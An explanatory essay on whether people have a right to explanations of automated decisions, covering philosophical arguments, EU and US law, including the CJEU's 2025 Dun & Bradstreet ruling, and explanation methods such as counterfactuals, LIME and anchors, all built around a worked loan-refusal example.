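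The bank could break the results down further. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants had totals below 600 and one of them repaid, while the other 20 had totals from 600 to 639 and four repaid. Refusals are then right about 99 per cent of the time in the lower group and 80 per cent in the upper one. The loan applicant, with 512 points, is in the lower group, so the bank can tell her that its refusal was very probably right.

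But that assurance depends on 512 being her correct total. If the missed payment 12 months ago belonged to someone else, and her own last one was 38 months ago, she should have had 642 points and the bank's rule would have approved her. More testing would help the bank estimate how often such mix-ups happen, but it would not reveal the one in her file.

It also matters which success rate the bank quotes. Suppose it considers 1,000 applications and decides 95 per cent of them correctly, which leaves 50 mistakes. Suppose also that it refuses 100 applications. If all 50 mistakes were refusals, half of the people it refused should have had their loans.

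Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction is reasonable for vegans in general, because their diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood condition tend to have too much iron. He can accept that the model is 95 per cent accurate and still have a good case that he is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. To make that case, he has to know that the prediction was based on his diet, and he needs enough medical knowledge to see why it shouldn't have been.

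### Taylor's case for judging outcomes

A person in Yaojun's position needs an explanation that somebody can give. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that such explanations are generally available. She agrees that they would help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals and detect wider social harm. But, like Vredenburgh, she holds that a right must also justify the burden it imposes.

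Taylor relies on two fairly uncontroversial claims about explanation. First, we can at least partly explain an event by identifying a *difference maker*, a factor without which the event would not have happened. If the window would not have broken unless someone threw the rock, the throw helps explain why it broke. Second, a good explanation suits the person asking. An engineer who asks about a car theft may want to know how the glass broke, whereas the thief's friend wants to know why he did it.

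Together these claims make the demand for explanation stricter than it looks. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it refused her because she lacks a long-term loan history. This may be enough if she only wants to improve her chances, but to know whether the refusal was fair, she has to find out why loan history counts. A long loan history might indicate that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might only correlate with being well off, in which case the rule could entrench inequality. To settle this, she needs what Taylor calls a *reason explanation*, which gives the motivation behind an action.

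Taylor thinks automated systems often cannot supply these things. In a complex model, nobody may be able to find the difference makers. Even if an ideal observer could, that would not help the actual people the explanations are meant for. Asking a program for its reasons is stranger still, like asking a cloud why it rained. If people got everything the argument calls for, banks and many other institutions would face far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever have.

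She therefore recommends judging opaque systems by what they do. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich or hamper social mobility, that is reason enough for a political response, however the systems reach those decisions. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

The argument about reasons is the least convincing part. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company using it, but replies that companies often hide those too. But hidden reasons still exist, and a regulator can order a bank to disclose them. Taylor says it is reasonable to judge a secretive company by its results until it becomes more open. This is sensible advice for an outsider, but as public policy it would let companies avoid giving reasons by staying secretive.

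Her proposal does have an advantage over explaining decisions one at a time, which is that it can reveal patterns of error across many cases. Suppose that 50 of the 100 refused applicants came from a poor district and 50 from a rich one, and that four of the five wrong refusals were in the poor district. The error rate would be 8 per cent there and 2 per cent in the rich district. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but it could not be if the same rates held over thousands of refusals. No applicant would discover the pattern from a letter about her own case, however detailed.

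### A double standard for people and machines

Taylor's remark about bank managers fits a broader complaint by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019). In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they argue that many proposals for explainable AI hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons do not reveal the mental processes behind them. A loan officer may prefer a well-groomed applicant to a dishevelled one without realising it. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. A review that Zerilli and colleagues cite found that prejudicial publicity affects both judges and jurors.

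The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports research suggesting that people only imagine they understand how other people decide. The researchers conclude that stricter transparency standards for algorithms that are more accurate than people may harm social welfare. The magazine agrees, provided someone first shows that the algorithms are more accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of explaining behaviour: by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, those reasons explain her evening, and a list of her brain states would add nothing useful. Zerilli and colleagues think automated decisions should be explained in this everyday way, for example by stating how much weight each factor had or what would have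 changed the result.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument therefore does not show that a good track record is enough. They say there should be a right to explanation, and they disagree with others only about its form. They criticize, among others, a UK House of Lords committee that wanted to delay the use of systems that could substantially affect people's lives until the systems could fully explain their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues would make the required transparency depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

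Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argue instead that machines should meet a higher standard than people. One of their arguments uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the plane was going up, but this explanation would omit the crucial fact that its design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than a brain's, and so bear more responsibility for it.

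They also argue that everyday explanations are sometimes unavailable. A network that recognises dogs in pictures might rely on a formula that includes the seventh power of one pixel's colour value divided by the cube of another's. Nobody knows how to translate this into a belief about dogs. Nobody can check whether an approximate translation matches what the network does either, so the only explanation left is an account of the network's design.

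The crash is a good reason not to rely on results alone, since a system can pass every test in which its sensors work and still fail when they don't. But investigators needed to know about the design, whereas a loan applicant would learn little from a description of a network's layers. The argument about dogs may even help Taylor, because if the only available explanation means nothing to applicants, the bank has to choose a more understandable model or fall back on results.

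Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but denies that their opacity is equally safe. Human decision processes evolved slowly and are much alike in everyone, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. Opaque AI systems change quickly, vary widely, and may fail in ways that no person would. For example, a system might discriminate by race in new ways and conceal it in new ways. If stability, uniformity and safety are what matter, a stricter standard for machines is not a double standard, because it would apply equally to people who were as unpredictable.

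Testing can reveal some new kinds of failure, but testers must choose which groups and situations to compare, and they may not think of the one where the system fails. Knowing what a model relies on would help them choose.

Even a single standard could require explanations. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard for administrative decisions that AI supports. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language.

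### What explanations cost and who can use them

Holding people and machines to the same standard does not settle whether explanations are worth their drawbacks. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a general account of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

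The number of such cases depends partly on scale. If five refusals in every hundred are wrong, a lender that refuses 200,000 people a year makes 10,000 mistakes. Explanations would expose only some of them. A person whose file contains a stranger's missed payment may spot the error at once, but someone whose file is accurate, and who would have been a better borrower than most people like her, may find nothing to dispute. Karlan and Kugelberg could add that letting applicants check their files would catch the mix-ups more cheaply. Still, rarity is a doubtful reason for denying a right, just as few people think courts should stop hearing appeals against criminal convictions because most of them fail.

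Grote and Paulo's *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025) questions whether people could use the explanations they received. As Huang and Grote summarise it, interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and one cannot assume that laypeople have both. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues report a user study that lends this some support, since people read more into explanations than the explanations contained.

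Grote and Paulo favour a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Huang and Grote describe its division of labour, in which experts document, validate, audit and monitor the system, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. One attraction of this arrangement is that developers and decision makers have to show that the system is reliable, rather than relying on a person who contests a decision to find the error herself.

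The worry about understanding applies to some explanations more than others. The applicant doesn't need statistics to see that 400 plus 112 is less than 640, and Vredenburgh would give people expert help with anything harder. The comparison with medicine is also weak in an important way, because a patient who reacts badly to a drug will often notice, and her doctor can stop the treatment. Someone who is wrongly refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so neither she nor the bank finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

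### Which claims a good record satisfies

Huang and Grote object that Taylor, Grote and Paulo, and Karlan and Kugelberg all leave out the agency of individuals. The objection is fair, but a good record does satisfy some of the claims to an explanation, mainly those that concern the system as a whole. If the law asks for reasons in order to improve decisions, evidence that the decisions are good serves that aim more directly than any letter. Independent tests may also help customers decide whether to trust the bank. (Buijsman, in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews four papers which argue that trust in algorithms does not require explanation, and finds that they leave room for doubt.)

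A good record is weaker evidence that power is legitimate. Suppose the bank could predict defaults slightly better by taking applicants' religion into account. Citizens would still have good grounds to forbid the practice, but they couldn't discover it from the success rate. Somebody would have to find out what information the model uses. Public reason raises the same difficulty. The fact that 95 of 100 refused applicants would have defaulted is a reason any citizen could accept for refusing loans by some rule, but it doesn't show that every part of this rule is acceptable.

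Behrends and colleagues defend duties of consideration, which are partly duties to be accurate. Test results are direct evidence of accuracy, but a bank with an excellent record may still have ignored the payslip that a particular applicant sent.

The record doesn't help an applicant plan. She could know that the bank's refusals are right 99 times in 100 and still have no idea how to get a loan next time. A customer whom the bank has wronged can't learn from the record what happened to her. The applicant who is about to emigrate has a similar complaint, because she asked why the bank refused her and it replied with a statistic about other people.

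Proof that a system works well may even weaken due process. If the applicant challenges the refusal, the bank can answer that it is right 95 times out of 100. She cannot rebut this without information about her own case, and the bank could give the same answer to each of the five people it had wrongly refused.

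## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

If the loan applicant lives in the European Union and a program alone refused her, the bank must reply with more than the program's success rate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to know how the program reached its result. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. The EU's highest court then answered part of the question in a dispute over a phone contract.

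### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

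Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that obtains someone's data must tell her if it makes automated decisions of this kind. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what the processing is likely to mean for her. Under Article 15, she can ask for the same information, along with the data the organisation holds about her.

The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators set out a law's purpose. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. In Recital 71, the legislators wrote that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

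### The dispute about a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Organisations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they have decided anything, so it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they concluded that it requires no more. They also pointed out that the legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital. On this view, the applicant could learn that the bank looks at payment records and income, but not why it refused her.

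Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, at the very least to exercise her rights under the GDPR, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and particular accounts can be separated so neatly. The loan case supports this doubt, because anyone who has both formulas and the applicant's three figures can work out that she got 512 points. The argument is weaker for a neural network, since a person could run the network on the applicant's file, get the same refusal and still not understand it.

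Others avoided the question. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommended holding AI systems, for now, to about the same standard of explanation as people, and found this usually technically feasible but sometimes burdensome. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, a legal article that shares its title with Vredenburgh's paper, declined to take a position on the GDPR and focused on the AI Act. As late as 2026, Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* described whether the right exists as the main dispute in the research.

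### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but in 2019 a federal court found that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

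CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who said that she should receive at least:

- the personal data the agency had used;
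- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To check the agency's answer, the expert also wanted a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because CK had been told that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

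### What "meaningful information" means

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" required. The judges began by comparing translations, since every language version of an EU law is equally authoritative. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The English and German words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

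The CJEU then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively express their view of a decision or contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. This is close to Selbst and Powles's position. The case for treating the existence of this right as an open question is much weaker than it was before 2025, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22.

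The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so an algorithm or other complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

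The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

In the loan case, a short letter would probably meet this standard. The bank could say that it used the date of the applicant's last missed payment, the number of her recent credit applications and her monthly income. It could then explain that a credit agency turned the payment record and the applications into a score of 400, and that the bank added 112 points for income, which left her 128 points short of the 640 she needed. The letter could also say that the bank would have approved the loan if her last missed payment had been 38 months ago instead of 12. An applicant who had never missed a payment would see from this letter that the payment record was wrong.

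However, the judgment's suggestion about different data does not specify which changes an organisation must mention, or how many. The bank could therefore choose to mention only that the applicant would have to earn 6,000 euros a month.

A company could also send a clear, concise explanation that is false, and the customer would often have no way to tell. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the agency was telling the truth about its method. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under the general right of access, and that the agency must explain any difference between the score it reported to her and the one behind the refusal. But it did not adopt the expert's list or give her the other people's scores.

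National courts had earlier required less than the CJEU did. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning the importance of each factor across all cases. He points out that these can mislead people, since income might carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decided a particular applicant's case. Aggregate weights alone seem unlikely to satisfy the 2025 judgment, which requires an explanation of how the organisation used the person's own data to reach the result in their case.

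### How courts weigh trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula can easily qualify. Górski describes earlier cases in which people demanded source code or formulas, and courts concluded that they were not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores.

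An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because a country cannot decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order partial disclosure, but secrecy should not be a reason to tell the person nothing.

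This procedure also helps a little with the problem of false explanations, because someone independent of the company sees the protected information. But that happens only if the company claims secrecy or the customer complains, so a company that sends a plausible letter and claims no secret may never have to show its formula to anyone.

An explanation need not include the formula, which avoids some conflicts with secrecy, but it can still reveal the formula. The loan agency's formula contains only three fixed numbers (400, 5 and 20). A competitor who knew the form of the rule could work them out from the scores and figures of three suitably different applicants. This would be far more difficult with a large neural network, so the companies with the simplest and most explainable models may have the most reason to worry about secrecy.

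### Newer rules for credit and for AI

The bank's customer may now rely on a more specific law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender must then give her a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

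As Górski points out, "involves" sets a much lower bar than the GDPR's "solely". A bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve what the computer recommends. (Under the GDPR this manoeuvre is also less promising than it was, because the CJEU's 2023 judgment on the German agency SCHUFA treats a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.)

The directive also limits what a lender may consider, so an applicant can check the explanation against those limits. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as religion, and may not rely on credit history alone. The bank in the loan case meets the last requirement because it also adds points for income. But it ignores expenses, and an applicant who learned this could argue that the assessment was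 unlawful, even if the bank had done every calculation correctly.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has its own right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes credit scoring that can deny someone a loan in the high-risk category. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

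| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of automation | The decision rests solely on automated processing | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The lender | The organisation using the system |
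| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the automated processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Related rights in the same rules | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, contestation | A hearing for her view, review of the assessment and decision | None in Article 86 itself |

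In a process with several stages, the phrase "main elements of the decision" could include a human reviewer's reasons as well as the program's output. The GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" refers more narrowly to the automated part.

Borrowers may seldom be able to use Article 86, though. Its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the credit directive therefore rules it out for credit scoring. This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan, but less clearly right for loans outside the directive, such as mortgages. A mortgage borrower would have to rely on the GDPR, and could need Article 86 if a person had taken part in the decision.

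### When the AI Act's right begins

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made it uncertain when Article 86 of the AI Act will apply. Legislators postponed many duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring.

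Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not mention Article 86's right to explanation. People therefore formally have that right already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. A rejected job candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

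The candidate's reading fits the text at least as well, but even under that reading, an employer may owe an explanation and lack the information to give one until Article 13 of the Act applies. That article requires developers to give the organisations that use their systems enough information to interpret the output, and it is among the duties the legislators postponed.

The omnibus amends the AI Act and two other regulations but does not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The CJEU based its 2025 judgment on the existing wording.

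### Specific reasons in US credit law

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the person that they can request them. Saying that the person failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so a US bank would break the law if it told the applicant only that she scored 512 and needed 640.

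The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

Suppose that, on average, people who just reach 640 points last missed a payment 32 months ago, have made 1 recent credit application and earn 2,500 euros a month. Suppose also that the averages for all applicants are 24 months, 2 applications and 3,800 euros.

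| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference | Average for all applicants | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Months since last missed payment | 60 | 160 | −100 | 120 | −60 |
| Recent credit applications | −60 | −20 | −40 | −40 | −20 |
| Monthly income | 112 | 100 | +12 | 152 | −40 |

Her missed payment is the most important reason under either method. Her income is the second most important reason when she is compared with all applicants, but it is not a reason when she is compared with people who just passed. The bank could lawfully use either method in its letter to her. Each set of reasons would be true for its own comparison, but she would probably draw different conclusions from each about what to do next.

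The commentary also allows lenders to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The bank could write only "recent missed payment" and "number of credit applications". The CJEU requires more than this, since a list of two factors describes very little of a procedure. But a short list is easy to understand, and the lender has to choose what mattered most instead of hiding it in a long description.

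Complex models make it harder for lenders to choose which reasons to give. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises lenders, said in a circular that lenders may not use an algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The bureau did not accept a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample list if that reason did not accurately describe why they had made the decision.

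The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the duty in the statute remained. The withdrawal therefore gave banks with inscrutable models no right to send vague letters, but it removed a clear official statement, which customers could cite, that a model's complexity was no excuse. Their account of the right to explanation also discusses Colorado's SB 26-189, which will apply from 1 January 2027.

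### Due process and the Houston teachers

A person affected by a US public body's decision may also be able to rely on the Constitution. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a private company's program, which used pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to the pupils' progress. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. The company kept its program secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores.

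The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge refused to decide its claim about unfair procedure in the district's favour before trial. The parties then settled, so no court gave a final judgment on what the district had to disclose. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes the ruling as holding that teachers could not exercise their right to due process without the "value-added equations, computer source codes, decision rules, and assumptions", but its conclusion that US courts have recognised a constitutional right to explainability goes too far.

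The case is still useful because the teachers wanted what the CJEU considers an inadequate explanation. A page of equations would not have told most of them why they had received a low rating, but it would have allowed an expert to recalculate the scores and look for mistakes. The two courts were addressing different needs, so there is no contradiction in requiring an organisation to provide a short explanation to the person affected and the full formula to someone who can check it. The Houston judge also suggested that the district could stop using the scores, a remedy that would not require the company to reveal its secrets.

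*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* also treats a case about COMPAS, the criminal risk program, as support for a constitutional right, but Górski's account suggests the opposite. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the program's use in sentencing, although its formula was secret, because the judge had separate grounds for the sentence. In any case, constitutional due process restricts public authorities, so the loan applicant could not rely on it against a private bank.

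### Should the law require a justification?

An applicant who is told the "procedure and principles actually applied" may still wonder why the bank considers 640 points the right threshold. Górski thinks the law should be read to cover such questions, and argues that a right to explanation must include a legal justification as well as a technical account. For a credit refusal, the justification would resemble the reasons a court gives for a ruling, and would cite the terms of the loan contract as well as the law.

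His evidence is that technical explanations often mean little to people outside the field. In his earlier research with colleagues, lawyers were shown texts with the most influential passages highlighted by a program, and did not know what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations unlike the arguments they normally work with. He concludes that a company can send customers this kind of material and formally comply with the law without telling them anything they can use. The studies involved lawyers rather than borrowers, but if trained professionals struggled, most bank customers probably would too.

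Górski also finds support in guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under these guidelines, organisations should say which categories of data they use and why they consider them relevant. He adds that the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision. In 2023 it fined a bank 300,000 euros for refusing to tell a customer with a good credit record and a high income why its program had denied him a credit card.

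His argument from the wording of the credit directive is weaker. He takes the reference to "significance and effects" as a sign that lenders must provide more than the system's logic. They must, but the phrase concerns the effects of automated processing "on the decision". A bank could comply without defending its use of the agency's score, by telling the applicant that the score supplied 400 of her 512 points and that she needed 640.

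Górski also dismisses numbers too quickly. He considers formulas and weights useless to consumers, but the applicant can learn a lot from knowing that each month without a missed payment adds 5 points. He suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of technical tools, with expert rules to catch errors. A letter written this way would need checking against the calculation, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure the organisation actually followed. His proposal is best understood as an addition to that requirement.

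Other researchers have tried to translate the legal requirements into terms that engineers can test. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses three properties: faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects what actually produced the output), robustness (whether it stays stable when the case changes slightly) and complexity (how much effort it takes to understand). It classifies each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each legal requirement, then ranks technical methods by how well they match. This makes the law easier to apply, but someone still has to interpret its wording. "Clear" plausibly means low complexity, but an engineer can't tell from the word "meaningful" how large an error is acceptable.

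In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They found that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly in correctness (their term for faithfulness) and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. A bank that uses such methods to explain a neural network may therefore send its customer a clear letter without knowing whether the letter describes the procedure "actually applied".

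## How are technical explanations made, and what do they leave out?

Companies that have to explain a complex model usually explain one output at a time. Four well-known methods are counterfactuals, local linear models, sufficient rules and Shapley attribution. Nobody has to understand the model's inner workings to use them, because a program feeds the model altered versions of a person's file and records how the output changes.

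The bank's stage of the loan case is simple enough that a reader can check the results by hand. The bank adds 4 points to the agency's score for every 100 euros of monthly income. The applicant has an agency score of 400 and earns 2,800 euros a month, so she has 512 of the 640 points she needs.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who learns that a lender refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

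To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and produces the desired output y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and d is the distance between the two cases. The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d is a penalty for large changes. The program keeps increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′.

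The loan applicant would reach 640 if she earned 6,000 euros a month, or if her income stayed the same and her score were 528. Finding the smaller change requires comparing euros with points. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the middle value. If this is 800 euros for income, the change in income has a size of 3,200 / 800 = 4. If it is 80 points for scores, the change in score has a size of 128 / 80 = 1.6, which is smaller. If it is only 20 points, the change in score has a size of 6.4, and the change in income is smaller. The answer therefore depends on how much other people's scores vary.

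Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. They asked what would have to change for each student's predicted grade to be average. When they ignored differences in scale between features, the search produced an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, both impossible. Adjusting for each feature's spread solved this. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the answer for each Black student they show included changing the student's race to white, with either measure.

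That result is evidence that the network treated these students differently because of their race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the result depends on.

### A simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program

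1. creates many variants of the case by changing or removing some of its features;
2. runs the complex model on each variant;
3. gives each variant a weight, which is smaller the further the variant is from the real case;
4. fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

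Here f(z) is the complex model's output for the variant z, D is the variant's distance from the real case x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and the weights in g are the explanation.

LIME can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern specific to that collection, which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

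LIME depends heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. If the bank's program outputs the total, LIME recovers the rule exactly, with 1 point for each point of the agency's score and 4 for each 100 euros. But suppose the program outputs only "approve" or "refuse", and LIME uses variants within 50 points and 1,000 euros of the applicant. The best variant totals only 450 + 152 = 602, so the program refuses them all and the fitted weights are zero, as though neither her score nor her income mattered. A wider neighbourhood would include some approvals and give different weights. Wachter and colleagues report that local models like these can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one variable.

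Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the complex model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and telling the user the result.

### A rule that is enough for the result

A reader of a LIME explanation also cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. In the review "This movie is not bad", the word "not" may count towards a positive rating, and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "This movie is not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes explaining an output with an if-then rule that states when it applies. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model almost always rates it positive, whatever the other words are.

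They call such a rule an *anchor* and judge it by two quantities:

- precision = the share of cases matching the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the real case;
- coverage = the share of all cases that match the rule.

The program builds a rule, called an anchor, by adding one condition at a time. At each step it tests candidate rules on sampled cases and keeps the most precise. It stops when the samples show, with high confidence, that the rule's precision has reached a set level, which was 95 per cent in the experiments. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

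For a model trained on data from the lending website Lending Club, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan. Another anchor, for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, included the conditions "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using that model for bail decisions would be unfair.

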